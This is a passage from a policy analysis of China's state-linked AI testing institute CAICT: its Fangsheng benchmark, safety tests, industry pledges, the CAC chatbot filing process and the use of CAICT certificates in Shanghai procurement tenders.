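ChinAI also notes that CAICT withholds the names of the models in most of its reported results. The totals still show that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were medium or high risk, because CAICT rated only four of the 15 better than medium. But a company choosing a coding model can't tell which two to avoid, and a developer with a high-risk model faces little public pressure to fix it. Withholding names matters especially for open-source models, because users run their own copies and the developer can't replace them all.

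CAICT also reports that the rate of harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 tripled under attack, a rise of 200 per cent. It does not name the model or give the starting rate, so the figure is of little use to anyone outside CAICT.

Companies may cooperate more with CAICT if it keeps names private, since they would not fear embarrassment. Publishing a detailed list of weak models could also help attackers. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the developers first and publish the names after a few months.

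For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register products for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme had expanded beyond chatbots to coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and agents that automate security work. It also included a measure of how independently AI can write code.

Voluntary registration makes these results less representative. CAICT could download open-source models and test them without the developers' help, but a company with a weak product can stay out of a voluntary round. If CAICT also publishes certificates with names but reports failures anonymously, buyers will see mostly favorable results.

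CAICT doesn't present its benchmark as a settled standard. It writes in the governance report that the industry has no authoritative, unified system of safety tests and that results from different institutions are hard to compare.

### Joint work with developers

CAICT also builds safety tests with companies whose models it evaluates. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 2,000 short questions on subjects such as Chinese law, discrimination, health and online rumours. Most of its authors work at Alibaba, two are from CAICT and one is from Nanjing University. They excluded questions about politics and ideology to avoid controversy.

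The test measures whether a model knows the relevant facts, which is different from whether it refuses dangerous requests. The main score, F, combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly (CO) with the share it gets right among those it attempts (CGA):

F = 2 × CO × CGA / (CO + CGA)

The paper evaluates 38 models, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark the answers, with some human checks. OpenAI's o1-preview came first with 73.1, followed by Alibaba's own Qwen-Max with 63.5 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k with 63.1. Only these three scored above 60, which the paper treats as the pass mark.

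There is no sign that Alibaba rigged the test, since an American model won by almost ten points. Alibaba's lead over ByteDance is too small to mean much, because the sampling error on 2,000 questions is about one point. Chinese SafetyQA also includes its questions, its code, and every model's name and score, so anyone can repeat the test. In these respects it is easier to check than most of CAICT's official results, even though a developer led the work.

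CAICT has also tested DeepSeek-R1 together with Ant Group, which signed the Commitments and develops AI itself. In this case CAICT did name the model. They found sensitive material in 6 per cent of its written reasoning. Working with one AI company to test another's model raises the same question of independence as using coding tasks that companies supply for Fangsheng.

### Could the pledges become regulation?

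Singer argues that the AIIA's involvement has been an early sign of Chinese regulation in the past. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made policy recommendations and drafted an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge (行业自律公约). He thinks this work became the foundation for later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and that the 2024 Commitments could foreshadow policy in the same way.

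This could happen because the people who write the pledges work closely with officials. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists the governance report's four authors as affiliated with CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

But Singer relies on only one earlier episode. He does not compare the wording of the old pledge with the rules that followed, or count the AIIA initiatives that led to nothing. The alliance and the regulators may also have been responding separately to the same public concerns.

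Events since December 2024 give his prediction limited support. Some of the pledges came after regulation. Zhang and colleagues explain that rules from 2023 already required security assessments before the release of many public AI services. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published draft guidelines on emergency response for generative AI in the same month as the Commitments, so work on the guidelines had probably already begun. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that MIIT and nine other bodies issued final measures on AI ethics review in April 2026. These are new rules from the ministry that guides the AIIA, but ethics review is not one of the six pledges.

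The best evidence for Singer's view is a CAICT-led industry standard project on how organisations manage the risks of an AI system throughout its life cycle. Much like the first pledge, it covers organisation, procedures and risk control. CAICT has also gained a role in national safety standards, as its Wei Kai is one of four vice-chairs of TC260's new working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

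The pledges on safety teams and risk procedures therefore have a good chance of entering standards. They are much less likely to lead to binding thresholds, which the companies never promised. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that regulators require such thresholds. Singer's precedent gives no reason to expect regulators to require Fangsheng testing, because it concerns the subjects they took up and does not involve a benchmark. If regulators did want a CAICT test to enforce the pledges, the AI Safety Benchmark would be a more natural choice than Fangsheng.

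## Whether the results count in regulation or procurement

A Fangsheng score could serve officially as a legal condition, evidence that a regulator accepts, a criterion in a public tender, or information for policymakers. In the table, a use is "documented" if a rule, tender or official account shows it, and "plausible" if it would suit the bodies involved but nothing shows it happening.

| Possible use | Evidence for Fangsheng | Nearest thing that does count |
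|---|---|---|
| Legal condition | Not found | A security assessment for filing with the CAC |
| Evidence for a regulator | Not found | The same assessment, plus the regulator's own checks |
| Tender criterion | Not found | CAICT certificates, documented in a Shanghai tender |
| Information for policymakers | Plausible | CAICT's public reports, which use Fangsheng data |

### How a chatbot reaches the public

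The main rules for public chatbots in China are the CAC's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers of these services must pass a security assessment and register with regulators before release. In practice, this applies to public chatbots and image generators.

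The company goes through four steps:

1. Security assessment: it tests the model against a bank of questions about the risks that TC260 has listed.
2. Provincial review: it applies to the local cyberspace office. Regulators get access to the model before release and check its performance themselves.
3. National review: the CAC must also approve the application.
4. Publication: the CAC adds the service to its public list. The company must then show the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.

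Concordia AI describes the first three steps and compares the process to licensing. Its account relies on a Chinese consulting company and other analysts, so some details may differ between provinces. Neither Concordia AI nor Zhang and colleagues mention a Fangsheng score, or any other capability ranking, at any step. A local office might accept one as an extra document, but there is no evidence that any office has asked for one.

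The company may also have to file its algorithm separately. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), rules from 2022 and 2023 require this for many services that recommend or generate content. The 2022 rules are about how a service treats its users. For example, it can't use their habits to charge them unfair prices, and it must offer a mode for minors. Han Kun doesn't list the algorithm's performance on difficult tasks among the main compliance points for the 2022 rules.

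A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's filed model only has to register the application with the local cyberspace office.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 applications had completed the simpler registration, according to the CAC's latest figures in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services was 302 at the end of 2024 and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

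The pace of testing is another reason to doubt that Fangsheng has a hidden role in filing. The CAC added 133 services in September and October 2026, while CAICT tested just over 200 models in its first six Fangsheng rounds, over more than a year. The counts are not strictly comparable, because one model can power several services. But if every new service needed a score, CAICT, which tests about once a quarter, would have to test far more often.

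### What the security test measures

TC260 first set out its security tests in a technical document in February 2024. They are now in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published in April 2025. The standard covers training data, model evaluation and monitoring after release, and sets numerical thresholds for the evaluation. It lists 31 risks in five areas: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability.

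The standard is only recommended, but it turns the legal requirements of the Interim Measures into concrete tests, so a company that ignored it would struggle to get through the filing process. Under Article 4 of the Measures, a provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in business, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

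The security test resembles a benchmark in form, because testers put questions to a model and count the acceptable answers. But Fangsheng's testers need to know whether the model got a mathematics question right, while the CAC needs to know whether an answer about a banned political subject breaks content rules. A fluent, well-informed answer on such a subject may be worse than a refusal, so a brilliant model could fail a security test that a mediocre one passes.

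The two kinds of test overlap on reliability, because a model that invents facts would do badly on a capability test and could also mislead the public. But even a good reliability result would cover only part of what the CAC wants to know, and it would be hard to see in an overall capability score that also includes mathematics, coding and other skills.

Fangsheng ranks models, while the CAC's filing process covers a whole service, including the filters and instructions that a company puts around its model. A Fangsheng score therefore doesn't show whether those filters work. Two companies' chatbots could run on the same model, with the same Fangsheng score, and one chatbot could still produce far more prohibited content than the other.

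CAICT belongs to a ministry, MIIT, but this would make little difference because MIIT is responsible for developing the industry, while the CAC is responsible for what reaches the public. The CAC could decide to trust an MIIT institute's tests, but those tests would have to cover the 31 risks. There is no evidence that the CAC accepts even CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark in place of the required assessment.

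### Help for regulators

中国信通院 gives no example of a regulator using Fangsheng, although it presents help for regulators as one use of benchmarks in general.

Fangsheng results might help enforce the CAC's rule that an app must name the filed model it runs on. A dishonest company could name one model and use another. If CAICT had detailed results for both, an unexpected pattern of scores might reveal the substitution. However, CAICT says that detecting one model disguised as another still depends on watermarks, hidden signals that a developer builds into its model. Fangsheng scores alone would be weak evidence for punishing a company.

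Local governments already pay for some testing connected with the filing process. In a 2025 tender document, *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务*, the industrial development office of Shanghai's Xuhui District offered up to 1.25 million yuan for a contractor to train local AI companies in the rules, coach them through filing and registration, and regularly test the safety of their algorithms until the end of September 2026. The district wanted every company that should file to do so.

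The district was buying safety tests, which fit the CAC's requirements better than a capability ranking does. It was also providing outside testing as a subsidised service, which suggests that the law did not already require companies to buy it, although governments do sometimes subsidise compliance.

### Could outside testing become compulsory?

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still has no single national AI law, but that the government plans to speed up work on one. Progress has been slow so far, as the State Council's legislative plan for 2024 already listed an AI law as under preparation. In July 2024, according to Concordia AI, an official in the legislature signalled that lawmakers would move gradually and might rely on existing rules or minor legislation.

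The one relevant change to an existing law is the October 2025 update to the Cybersecurity Law, which added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. Regulators could use this as a basis for demanding more tests, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention any new duty to have an outside body test a model.

A search of news coverage and a limited set of legal summaries found no 2026 law or draft law that would make third-party testing compulsory. Any exception is most likely to be in local rules. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI legislation as a way to explore approaches to future safety rules, so a testing requirement could begin in one city or province and spread.

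Even then, lawmakers would have to decide which risks to test, which standard to use and which laboratories to approve. They could approve CAICT as a laboratory without making Fangsheng the required test.

### What earns points in a tender

CAICT certificates earn points in public procurement. In 2026, Minhang District in Shanghai invited bids for a platform for its departments to run large models. The tender covered servers, software for managing the models, and nine AI assistants for tasks such as drafting official documents, proofreading, writing up meetings and explaining government support to businesses.

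The district scored bids out of 100:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Twelve key technical requirements | 24 |
| Project team | 15 |
| Price | 10 |
| Implementation plan | 10 |
| Research and development capability of the software's maker | 10 |
| Everything else, including training, support and compatibility | 31 |

The district scored CAICT's certificates as part of the software maker's research and development capability. It gave two points if the model-management software had reached Level 4 or above for model development under CAICT's assessment method for large pre-trained models (大规模预训练模型技术和应用评估方法). It gave another two points for Level 4 or above in product capability under CAICT's method for generative AI products (生成式人工智能技术及产品评估方法). The remaining six points in this category were for the software maker's involvement in a recognised laboratory and for its patents.

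To earn the points, a bidder had to attach each certificate, stamped by the software's maker. It could still win the contract without them.

Four points out of 100 may seem trivial, but they were worth a lot in this tender because price counted for so little. The price score was:

Price score = 10 × lowest bid / bidder's own bid

Suppose one bidder offers the lowest price but has no certificates, while a rival has both certificates and is otherwise equal. The first bidder gets 10 points for price. The rival could charge two-thirds more and still tie, with 6 points for price and 4 for the certificates, provided its bid was within the budget. One certificate would offset a price 25 per cent above the lowest. A software company that sells to local governments therefore has a strong commercial reason to go through CAICT's assessments, even though they are voluntary.

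These certificates resemble Trusted AI grades, although the tender does not use that name, and are not Fangsheng results. They assess the software that manages the models rather than the models' capabilities. The district's scoring rules include no points for a Fangsheng score or rank.

When the district cared about particular models, it named them. It gave up to six points for AI chips that worked with five listed models, and up to six more for management software that did. The list had two versions of DeepSeek-R1, two of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and one of Alibaba's Qwen3. ERNIE 4.5, known in Chinese as Wenxin 4.5, had come first for basic capability in Fangsheng's April 2025 ranking. The simpler explanation for the list is that all five models are openly available, which suits a government that wants to run them on its own servers, though officials may also have known about the ranking.

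A Fangsheng rank would also be awkward to use in a tender. A model could drop from first to fourth between the announcement and the bid deadline, and the evaluator would need the full table to check a bidder's claim. A buyer could avoid some of these problems by requiring a minimum score in a named round, but this would still favour models that CAICT had happened to test.

No tender naming Fangsheng has turned up, but the evidence consists of only two tenders, Minhang and Xuhui, both from Shanghai's government procurement website. Neither is from a state-owned enterprise. The Minhang tender shows that CAICT certificates can earn points, but not how common such clauses are across China.

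State-owned enterprises use other CAICT assessments. CAICT has used its AI data quality system, ADAQ, to assess data sets at several enterprises owned by the central government, and found missing details, repeated content, data unrelated to the business, and formatting errors. It is plausible, then, that some of these companies also ask for CAICT certificates when they buy AI products. If so, that would be evidence of CAICT's influence, not Fangsheng's.

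A draft industry standard could make benchmarks more relevant to procurement. CAICT lists a project, 2024-1333T-YD, on how to classify and grade large models. If MIIT approves the standard, a buyer could ask for a model with a certain grade, much as Minhang asked for Level 4 software. CAICT might use Fangsheng's questions to determine the grade, but the project's title doesn't require this.

### What policymakers see

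There is a better case that Fangsheng has some influence on policy, where results can be useful without legal force. CAICT uses Fangsheng data in its public industry survey to chart how leading Chinese and foreign models have changed over time, so both companies and officials can use the findings.

These charts could inform decisions such as how to allocate research funding. A ministry that saw Chinese models trailing in reasoning might shift money from general chatbots to reasoning research. Repeated tests would then show whether the gap was closing, but not whether the money was the reason.

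But CAICT presents this use only as a possibility. It does not name a policy that MIIT has based on Fangsheng, or a budget that changed because of a result. The lack of a citation is weak evidence that MIIT ignores the results, because officials can read their own institute's findings without mentioning them in public. Someone at MIIT probably looks at the results, but how much weight officials give them is unknown.

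The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is the main national policy on using AI across the economy. In the survey, CAICT describes it as a way to spread AI and encourage businesses built around it. CAICT does not say that the policy names Fangsheng or requires a benchmark.

A newer plan for AI in software came out shortly before CAICT launched Fangsheng-Code 2.0 in September 2026. According to ITBear科技资讯, the plan calls for 100 *biaogan* (标杆) applications of agent software by 2028. The word is sometimes translated as "benchmark", but here it means a model for others to follow, not a test. ITBear presents the new coding benchmark as fitting the wider shift towards AI in software, but does not report that the plan mentions Fangsheng. CAICT would be a reasonable choice to help select the 100 applications, but that is only a possibility so far.

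No source found for this report links Fangsheng to MIIT's plan for AI in manufacturing either. The evidence for all three policies comes from summaries and related coverage, so one of the full texts could still name a benchmark.

Such a clause would matter because local governments use national policies to justify what they buy. Minhang cited the 2024 guide to AI standards, the Interim Measures and Shanghai's own AI plan to justify its platform. If a ministry named Fangsheng in a plan, district officials would have a reason to put it in their scoring rules, even if the plan did not require it.
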